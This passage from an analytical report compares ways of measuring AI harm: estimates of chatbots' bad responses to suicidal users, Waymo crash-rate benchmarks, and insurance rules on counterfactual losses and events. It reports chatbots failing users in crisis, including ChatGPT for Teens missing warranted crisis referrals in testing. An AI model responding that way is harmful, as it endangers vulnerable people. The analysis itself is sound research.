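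The fall in the failure rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. An error in the number of users would largely cancel out of the rate, because it would affect relevant conversations and bad responses alike, but an error in the test results would not. OpenAI chose test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless applied these rates to every relevant conversation. If ordinary conversations went wrong only a tenth as often, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would be the same, provided that the tests overstated the failure rate by the same factor in both years.

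OpenAI's definition of a bad response is also broader than the one in the monitoring question. It covers any response that does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so it could include a sympathetic reply with a minor omission. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Under the study's assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went wrong in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number was therefore slightly lower at the end of the two years than at the start, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. Annual totals don't show this pattern, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

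That December figure depends on a fall in the failure rate from 60 to 8 per cent, and OpenAI's other evidence suggests a smaller improvement. Clinicians who graded 630 responses found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A reduction of that size would lower the failure rate from 60 to only 29 per cent. About 105,000 conversations a week would then have gone wrong in December 2025, more than three times as many as in January 2024.

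### The missing baseline

The study compares one year with another, so it can't show how many people would have harmed themselves if they had never used a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis needs to measure net harm. To do that, researchers would have to count injuries or deaths rather than bad responses, since a world without chatbots would have no chatbot responses to count.

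Suppose that 1 million suicidal people talk to chatbots in a year. If bad responses cause 500 suicide attempts and good responses prevent 800, chatbots reduce the number of attempts by 300. If good responses prevent only 200, chatbots add 300 attempts, even though the number of bad responses could be the same.

#### Why population rates don't settle it

Comparing chatbot users with the general population does not show whether ChatGPT protects its users or endangers them. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 5 per cent of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, and about 1.4 per cent had made a plan. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15 per cent is much lower than either, but multiplying it by 52 weeks gives 7.8 per cent, which is higher than both.

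The yearly share depends on how often the same people show signs of suicidal planning. For a fixed set of users, it would be 0.15 per cent if the same people showed signs every week and 7.8 per cent if a different group did each week. It would match the survey's 1.4 per cent if each person who showed signs did so in five or six weeks of the year, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the typical number of weeks.

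The two sources also depend on different kinds of disclosure. The survey asks people directly, while OpenAI can detect only what they choose to type. Some users never mention their suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and others tell only the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died after months of worsening mental health, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Researchers don't know how often people confide only in a chatbot. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study that asked 58 people with depression or anxiety where they would turn for help, describes the rate of people intending to use chatbots as unknown.

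Even perfect measurements would not eliminate selection bias, because people in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 have suicidal thoughts. Thirty of those 50 use a chatbot for support, as do 285 of the other 950. Suicidal thoughts are then more than three times as common among users (30 of 315, or 9.5 per cent) as among non-users (20 of 685, or 2.9 per cent), even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

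### Trials of chatbots as treatment

Researchers can remove the selection problem by deciding at random who gets a chatbot. Most trials so far have measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, and their results are moderately encouraging.

A control group helps show how much of an improvement a chatbot caused. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had no control group. It followed 299 US adults who used a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where some of the researchers work. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, which is a large improvement. But everyone in the study had at least moderate symptoms at the start, and people who sign up when they feel especially bad often improve without help. If similar people without the chatbot had improved by 0.5 standard deviations, the chatbot would have accounted for the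 other 0.43.

That is the average benefit for depression in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which combined 17 comparisons between chatbots and various control conditions among adolescents and young adults. An effect of that size would leave the average chatbot user better off than about two thirds of the control group. But individual results varied widely, and the most reliable benefits came from chatbots that choose from prewritten replies. Chatbots that generate their own text, as ChatGPT does, may have had a large effect, but it was not statistically significant.

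Some trials have tested generative chatbots directly. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, highlights a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, in which 210 people either had access to a purpose-built therapy chatbot or went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. A waiting list is close to a baseline of no treatment, so this result doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT would have the same effect. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, a design that can distinguish the effects of the two chatbots.

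None of this evidence offsets the 4 million bad responses, because a chatbot can relieve mild depression in thousands of people and still make a few suicidal users worse. Trials also often exclude people at high risk of suicide.

### Counting only teenagers or companion apps

Mengesha and colleagues treat all conversations the same regardless of the user's age. But they note that most of the prominent suicides that people blame on chatbots involve teenagers, so a regulator might reasonably count only teenagers' conversations. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent would probably be too low for that group. In a US government survey of high-school students in 2023, about 20 per cent said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, four times the adult rate. If the same ratio held for chatbot conversations, a million teenage users would have about 6,000 relevant conversations a week instead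 of 1,500.

The chatbots teenagers use may also fail more often than the study assumes. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The institute, which belongs to the non-profit Common Sense Media, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk".

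This rating uses a fixed standard. The institute requires a score of at least 95 per cent on five severe harms, and ChatGPT scored below that on three. A chatbot whose score rose from 70 to 90 per cent would still fail, although Mengesha and colleagues would probably classify the harm as Mitigating if use was also growing.

OpenAI disputes part of the assessment. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after the accounts are linked, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough. On the same day, OpenAI reported that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. That average is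 a poor guide to exposure among the small number in crisis, who may use it far more.

Companion apps, in which people talk to an invented friend or partner, could produce yet another verdict. The largest, Character.AI, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's improvements to ChatGPT don't show that Character.AI became safer. If its failure rate stayed the same, absolute harm would rise to 1.6 times its 2024 level while harm per conversation didn't change, so the method would return Unclassifiable. If the failure rate rose by a tenth, the verdict would be Escalating.

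Research on companion apps is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships after three weeks. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared posts by Reddit users who had started using companion chatbots with posts by similar people who had not. The companion users came to write more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more emotion in general, so some of the change may reflect greater openness rather than greater distress.

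### One death and a large population

In Sophie Rottenberg's case, the question under the but-for test is whether she would have lived if she had never used ChatGPT. She might have confided in her therapist instead, or told nobody. A record of her conversations with ChatGPT can't show which of these would have happened. Gomez and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with standing conditions.

Researchers can still answer the but-for question for a population, because they only need to compare totals. About 0.6 per cent of US adults reported a suicide attempt in the 2023 survey. Suppose researchers gave a chatbot to 300,000 randomly chosen adults and withheld it from another 300,000. If 1,980 people in the first group and 1,800 in the second attempted suicide within a year, their best estimate would be that the chatbot added 180 attempts, even though nobody could identify which people those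 were.

A trial would need about 270,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase of this kind. In a trial the size of Kuta and colleagues', with about 60 people per group, researchers should expect less than one attempt per group in a year. Nobody is likely to keep 270,000 people away from chatbots for a year. A company could more easily introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and, with their consent, compare later hospital admissions, but this would measure the safeguard's effect rather than the chatbot's. A cohort study based on health records could follow enough people without controlling who used a chatbot, but researchers would have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the distress that led some people to use it.

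## Self-driving car crashes compared with human drivers

US police forces record crashes and government agencies estimate how many miles people drive, so researchers can estimate how often human drivers crash. They have no comparable baseline for how many people would attempt suicide in a world without chatbots. Since 2021, companies that operate self-driving cars have also had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Most comparisons concern Waymo because it publishes how many miles its taxis drive without a human driver. Waymo's cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers build the human benchmark.

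### Crashes per million miles

Researchers count the cars involved in a given kind of crash, divide by the miles driven, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Waymo has done this for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
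|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals here account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, although it is also uncertain.

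Earlier comparisons gave similar results. Three months earlier, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82, 82 and 94 per cent for the same outcomes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a team at Waymo, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their peer-reviewed follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, where human drivers would have had 404.

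Press reports are a poor guide to how often self-driving cars crash. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The database had at most four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions, and the two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

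### Building the human benchmark

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages.

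The human and Waymo crash rates also have to use the same unit. Waymo's rate counts crashed vehicles, and a typical crash involves more than one. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look 44 per cent safer than they are.

#### Crashes that people never report

NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by about 47 per cent. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, for which it has no comparable estimate of underreporting.

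In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding crashes to the human total. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers. The researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. They decided that 78 per cent would not have been reported.

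| Waymo's driverless incidents, 2021–2024 | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| A reasonable person would or might report it | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| A reasonable person would report it | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row is the study's main result, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The top row compares every collision Waymo has to report, including minor scrapes, with only police-reported human crashes. This makes the same cars on the same roads look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

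The proportion of crashes that are minor depends just as much on the reporting rule, because a company could raise that proportion by reporting more scratches. Of all 736 incidents, which include other companies' cars, 95 per cent caused no injury or a minor one, compared with 81 per cent of the 159 that a reasonable person would or might report.

Using tows to measure crash severity can distort the comparison. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but companies also tow self-driving cars that have a damaged sensor and little other damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When any tow counted as serious, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No serious reversing crashes remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

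#### The wrong part of the Bay Area

Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the two teams' human benchmarks for injury crashes agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ widely in San Francisco.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
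| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The reduction in San Francisco injury crashes is 90 per cent by Waymo's method and 76 per cent by that of Teoh and colleagues, who found a reduction of only 35 per cent when they included crashes without injuries. The two estimates for injury crashes most likely differ because their benchmarks cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco during their study. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the right comparison here, because a human driver who took over a Waymo trip would be driving on the same dense streets.

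### Insurance claims and newer cars

Waymo's cars are modern, while the human benchmark includes old cars with worn brakes and no automatic emergency braking. Some of the gap in crash rates might come from the car rather than the software. Crash records are not enough to check this, because mileage data are rarely broken down by the age of the car.

The insurer Swiss Re had better data. Insurers know the model year of every car they cover, and a liability claim shows that someone is seeking to hold the insured driver or company responsible. (What insurers count as one event is a separate question.) In their first study with Waymo, over 3.8 million miles, Swiss Re's researchers found 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage than for human drivers and no claims at all for bodily injury. Their second study covered 25.3 million miles and added a benchmark of cars from model years 2018 to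 2021. Waymo gives these results:

| Type of claim | Reduction against all human-driven cars | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The newer cars are noticeably safer than the average human-driven car. If all human-driven cars produced 100 injury claims over a given distance, Waymo's would produce 8. That is a tenth of the newer cars' total, so the newer cars would produce about 80. Using the stricter benchmark therefore cuts the human claims by a fifth but lowers Waymo's reduction only from 92% to 90%. When a system's rate is already very low, even a large change in the benchmark has little effect on the percentage reduction.

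The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which company's cars are studied. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, arguably the fairest baseline for a taxi service. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate, but Cruise's was significantly higher. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

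### Why deaths need so many miles

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers would cover 83 million miles per death, compared with about 270,000 miles per injury crash on Waymo's benchmark.

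If a self-driving fleet has half the human rate of some event, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference once the fleet has driven far enough for human drivers to have had about 25 such events. That distance is about 25 divided by the human rate per mile.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 6.6 million |
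| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 16 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 119 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 2.1 billion |

Waymo drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace it would need another nine years to reach 2.1 billion miles. A larger improvement could be detected sooner. Detecting a 90 per cent reduction in deaths would take about 470 million miles, which Waymo could reach in 2027. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) said that its data set of 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators on board, was too small to assess deaths but large enough to track minor collisions.

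The absence of fatal crashes over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

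Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles driven by using simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar dangers, but reconstructions of human crashes can't include crashes that only a computer would cause.

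### The average driver or an attentive one

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog NYC (2026) considers this benchmark far too low, and Waymo once had similar doubts. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects comparison with "only the behavior of drivers at their worst" and proposes a "nominal safe driver" as the benchmark. In its simulations, Waymo still compares its software with a sober driver who is watching the hazard.

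Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If their injury crash rate were half the average driver's, Waymo's reduction would be 64 per cent compared with them, rather than the 82 per cent compared with the average driver. Their rate would have to be 82 per cent below average to match Waymo's.

Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare self-driving cars with either actual drivers or an attentive driver. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should compare them with its current drivers, since those are the people the taxis would replace. The comparison with an attentive driver is more useful to an engineer, because a crash that such a driver would have avoided points to a fixable problem, however badly other people drive.

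### Crashes caused and crashes suffered

Waymo's figures include every crash in which its car made contact with something while in operation, regardless of fault, which probably understates how well the cars drive. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor to 54 of its 64 police-reportable crashes.

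Counting only crashes that the self-driving car caused would have drawbacks, though. A car that brakes abruptly and needlessly may get hit from behind more often, and the driver behind will usually be legally at fault. The companies also write the crash accounts that researchers rely on. Jang had a language model read these accounts. Data on the point of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only 7 of them.

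Even the broader count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a driver swerves to avoid a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA but excludes it from the comparison. Police records also omit human drivers in that situation, so the comparison is fair, but an estimate of all the harm that driverless cars cause would have to include such crashes.

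### New kinds of failure

In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and a 2018 death caused by an Uber test car were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. Human drivers kill around 40,000 Americans a year without a comparable response.

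One explanation is that people mind strange accidents more. That preference would have to be strong to make Waymo's record worse than that of human drivers. Even if all 183 of Waymo's injury crashes had been of a kind no human would cause, each would have to count as much as 5.6 ordinary ones to outweigh the 1,024 expected from human drivers.

A better reason to give new failures extra weight is that they may reveal a fault shared by the whole fleet. We can infer little about other drivers from one drunk driver's crash, but every Waymo car with the same software may make the same mistake. Suppose a fault occurs once in a billion miles and kills 50 people each time. It would add 5 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate, yet there is a 76 per cent chance that it would not have appeared in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. An investigator should therefore treat a strange crash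 as a warning even if nobody is badly hurt. This is a reason to investigate sooner, but not to rate the crash as more severe, because the victim's injuries are no worse for being unusual.

### Who bears the risk

Unlike passengers, pedestrians and cyclists don't choose to be exposed to driverless taxis, and a fall in total injuries could hide a rise among them. Waymo's figures show 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists, which suggests there has been no such rise. Teoh and colleagues had too little data to confirm this for cyclists. They counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to 269 per cent above it.

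Fewer people are also at risk inside the car, because about half of the Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty. Jang found that 28 per cent of comparable driverless crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of human ones, and that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that gap. Having no driver to injure is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

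Empty cars also add traffic. Waymo argues that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if traffic grew by more than 80 per cent, which assumes that its passengers would otherwise have travelled by car. Suppose that half of a fleet's miles carry no passenger, and that only 30 per cent of passengers would have gone by car and the rest by train. A million driverless miles then replace 150,000 human ones. At the rates in Waymo's data, the fleet causes 0.67 injury crashes and prevents 0.57, a slight net increase, even though its injury crash rate per mile is 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers. If all the passengers would have gone by car, it would prevent 1.9.

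### At least as safe as the existing system

European rail engineers use a principle from transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues compare it with marginal risk. Under GAMAB, a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because only overall safety is compared, a designer may accept more danger from one source in return for less from another. A driverless train may therefore introduce new faults if it removes enough old ones.

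Based on the evidence for injuries, Waymo would pass this test against human drivers, while Cruise would have failed it on its record in San Francisco. The test doesn't measure how the remaining danger is shared among road users, so a regulator worried about cyclists would have to apply it to them separately.

The test becomes harder as technology improves, if regulators update the comparison. Suppose a new company's cars have 1.89 injury crashes per million miles, half the rate of human drivers. They pass if the existing system is human driving, but fail by a wide margin if it is Waymo's fleet, which has a rate of 0.67. Under the rail principle, a rival's good record therefore raises the standard for later companies. AI companies' competitor clauses work in the opposite direction, because a rival's weak safeguards can justify weaker ones.

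## How insurers measure a loss and define an event

Waymo's figures compare a fleet of cars with thousands of human drivers over millions of miles. An insurer often has to decide what would have happened to one business in one year, and pay accordingly. Insurers and their customers have gone to court over these counterfactuals. They have also had to agree on when many losses count as one event, which AI reporting laws mostly leave unclear.

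### The income a business would have had

Business interruption insurance pays for income that a business loses because of insured damage, such as fire damage. The insurer estimates what the business would have earned without the damage, then subtracts what it did earn and any costs it saved while it was closed. The policy sets a maximum period for this comparison, often 12 or 24 months.

To measure a loss, insurers usually start with the business's results from the previous year. Most policies contain a "trends clause", which adjusts those results for anything other than the insured event that would have affected the business. The UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), an official summary of a dispute over Covid closures, describes the aim as estimating "as nearly as possible" the results without the insured event.

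Suppose a fire closes a bakery from March to May, and the bakery's trade had been growing by 10 per cent a year.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income after ingredients, March to May last year | £120,000 |
| Expected this year, with 10% growth | £132,000 |
| Earned from a market stall during the closure | £20,000 |
| Other costs saved while closed | £7,000 |
| Loss | £105,000 |

If trade had been shrinking by 10 per cent instead, the expected income would be £108,000 and the loss from the same fire would be £81,000. The time horizon also affects the payout. If some customers stay away after the bakery reopens, costing it £5,000 a month for six months, a policy with a 12-month period pays another £30,000, while one that stops on reopening day pays nothing for those months.

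### An undamaged hotel in a devastated city

The trend adjustment is easy when the fire affects only the bakery, but much harder when a disaster also damages the area around it.

Mondaq's *Business Interruption Insurance* (2010) reports that Hurricane Katrina caused significant wind and water damage to the Windsor Court Hotel in New Orleans in 2005, and that the hotel's policy covered both physical damage and business interruption. Hurricane Rita struck the city soon afterwards. According to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Orient-Express Hotels Ltd v Assicurazionie Generali SA* (2010), a curfew lasted from 27 August until the end of September. The hotel stayed closed throughout September and October and reopened on 1 November.

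The owner, Orient-Express Hotels, claimed for the lost income. Its insurer, Generali, replied that the policy covered losses from damage to the hotel, so the right comparison was with an undamaged hotel in the same ruined city. Pinsent Masons' *Orient-Express Hotels Limited v Assicurazioni Generali Spa* explains that the surrounding area was effectively shut until the beginning of October, and that even an intact hotel would have lost its business. Three arbitrators accepted the insurer's argument, and an English court upheld their decision in 2010.

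To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the hotel normally earned $3 million a month, and that an undamaged hotel in the devastated city would have earned nothing in September and $1 million in October.

| What the assessor imagines away | Expected income, September and October | Actual income | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the damage to the hotel | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| The hurricanes and all their effects | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |

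With the insurer's baseline, the worse the hurricane is for the city, the less the hotel can claim. The hotel could not blame the evacuation instead, because its own damage would have kept it closed even if everyone had stayed. Either cause alone would have closed the hotel, so neither passed the but-for test. Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly*, which lists the case among the bad ones for policyholders, explains that the hotel could therefore recover nothing under this cover for losses the two causes produced together.

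The insurer had a reasonable point. An undamaged hotel across the street would also have had no guests, and insurance against property damage would have paid it nothing. It is not obvious why a hotel should be compensated for that lost income because its windows were broken.

A US federal appeals court heard the opposite complaint in 2010 from the Imperial Palace, a casino in Mississippi. The casino had unusually high revenue when it reopened after Katrina, because competitors were still closed, and it wanted the insurer to raise the casino's expected income to match. The court used sales from before the hurricane instead. It thus assumed that the storm had never come, whereas the English court had assumed an intact building after the storm, and each assumption led to the smaller payment.

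### Many causes acting together

Thousands of businesses faced the same problem at once during the pandemic. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, brought a test case to settle whether business interruption policies covered Covid closures. Eight insurers agreed to take part, and the courts examined 21 sample policy wordings.

Many of the policies covered losses from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. But the government had closed businesses in response to cases across the country. Suppose there were 10,000 known cases when it acted, 30 of them within 25 miles of a restaurant. Without those 30, the government would still have closed the restaurant. The insurers argued that the local cases therefore hadn't caused the loss, or that the other 9,970 outweighed them so heavily that they didn't count.

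The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in January 2021. If the but-for test were applied to every area, it would show that no area's cases had caused the closures, though together they plainly had. The court gave the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push is necessary or sufficient, yet all 20 cause the fall. The court held that every case of Covid up to the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure. The restaurant only had to show that at least one of those cases was within the 25-mile radius.

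The court applied similar reasoning to the baseline. Suppose a restaurant normally earns £100,000 a month, but in the weeks before it closes and its cover begins, fear of Covid cuts its income to £70,000 a month. The lower court would have let insurers take account of that fall, at least in some circumstances. The Supreme Court required them to use £100,000, because the fall and the closure both came from the pandemic. If roadworks would also have cost the restaurant £10,000 a month, the insurer could still reduce the expected income to £90,000.

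This was incompatible with *Orient-Express*, which the court overruled. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who gave the main judgment, had both ruled against the hotel a decade earlier, Hamblen as the judge and Leggatt as one of the arbitrators. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court's Application of Causation Principles Has Wide Implications* (2021) notes that the new rule applies only when the insured and uninsured causes have the same underlying origin. The hurricanes caused both the damage to the hotel and the damage to New Orleans. If an unrelated tourism strike had begun the same week, the insurer could still have deducted its effects.

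The court was interpreting contracts, so its decision doesn't set a general rule for measuring harm. Applying its reasoning to AI could also lead to double counting. Suppose 20 trading programs sell the same shares within a minute and wipe out £50 million of pension savings, though any 14 would have done the same damage. As with the asbestos mines, no single program passes the but-for test. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, each program is a cause of the full £50 million, which makes sense for deciding whether a pension fund's insurance should pay. But a database that recorded £50 million against every program would show a total of £1 billion, 20 times the actual loss.

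### One event or several

Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, to protect themselves against very large claims. A common type pays, for each event, the part of the insurer's loss above a fixed amount, up to a limit. The total payment therefore depends on the number of events.

Suppose 100 hospitals with the same insurer use billing software built on the same AI model. The model makes a mistake that costs each hospital £1 million. The insurer's reinsurance pays up to £40 million per event for losses above £20 million, and the full limit is available again for each new event.

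| How the contract divides the losses | Reinsurer pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|
| One event of £100 million | £40 million | £60 million |
| Two events of £50 million | £60 million | £40 million |
| Four events of £25 million | £20 million | £80 million |
| 100 events of £1 million | £0 | £100 million |

The hospitals' losses are the same in every row. Neither side always benefits from combining them into one event. The insurer does best with two events, because a single event exceeds the limit and 100 small ones never reach the minimum.

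#### Counting by the hour

Contracts for natural disasters often use an "hours clause", which treats all the damage within a fixed period as one event. Typical periods are 72 hours for a windstorm and 168 hours for a flood. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts, as long as periods don't overlap.

Suppose a storm causes £5 million of damage on its first day, then £30 million, £35 million, £20 million and £10 million on the next four. Under a 72-hour clause, an insurer that starts the period on the first day has two events, of £70 million and £30 million, and recovers £50 million from the reinsurance described above. If it starts the period on the second day, it has one event of £85 million and recovers £40 million, because the damage on the first and last days is too small to qualify. Under a 168-hour clause, the whole storm is one event and the insurer also recovers £40 million.

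An hours clause suits a storm because the damage happens within a few days, but it would split a slow AI failure into arbitrary pieces. If the hospitals' mistakes were spread evenly over 300 days, one would occur every three days, and no 72-hour period would contain enough of them to trigger the reinsurance.

#### Counting by the cause

Other contracts combine all losses from one "originating cause", which is broader than combining losses from one event. As the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, explained in *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), an event happens at a particular time and place, but a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. A flaw in a model's training is hard to describe as an event, since no hospital is harmed until it uses the software, but the flaw could easily be the originating cause of all 100 losses.

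The way an insurance contract defines an event can change the maximum payment by more than $1 billion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two aircraft meant two insured events, each with a limit of about $3.5 billion. Some of the insurers had agreed to a definition that combined losses from "one series of similar causes", and they had to pay for only one event. In 2004 a jury decided that nine others, whose wording lacked that definition, had to treat the attacks as two events, which raised the maximum total payment to about $4.6 billion.

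Europe's rules for banks treat computer failures with the same root cause as one incident, as an originating-cause clause would. California's threshold of 50 casualties in "a single incident" has no comparable definition, so a developer with a flawed model would have good reason to argue that each conversation was a separate incident.

### A hurricane scale for cyberattacks

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit body set up by the UK insurance industry, grades cyberattacks and computer failures from 1 to 5. It began publishing its work in February 2025 and models its scale on those for hurricanes and earthquakes. Under the rules in Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*, a grade depends on two numbers:

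- **Affected population:** how many organisations lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations.
- **Financial impact:** how much those organisations lost in total, including interrupted business, restored data and extortion payments.

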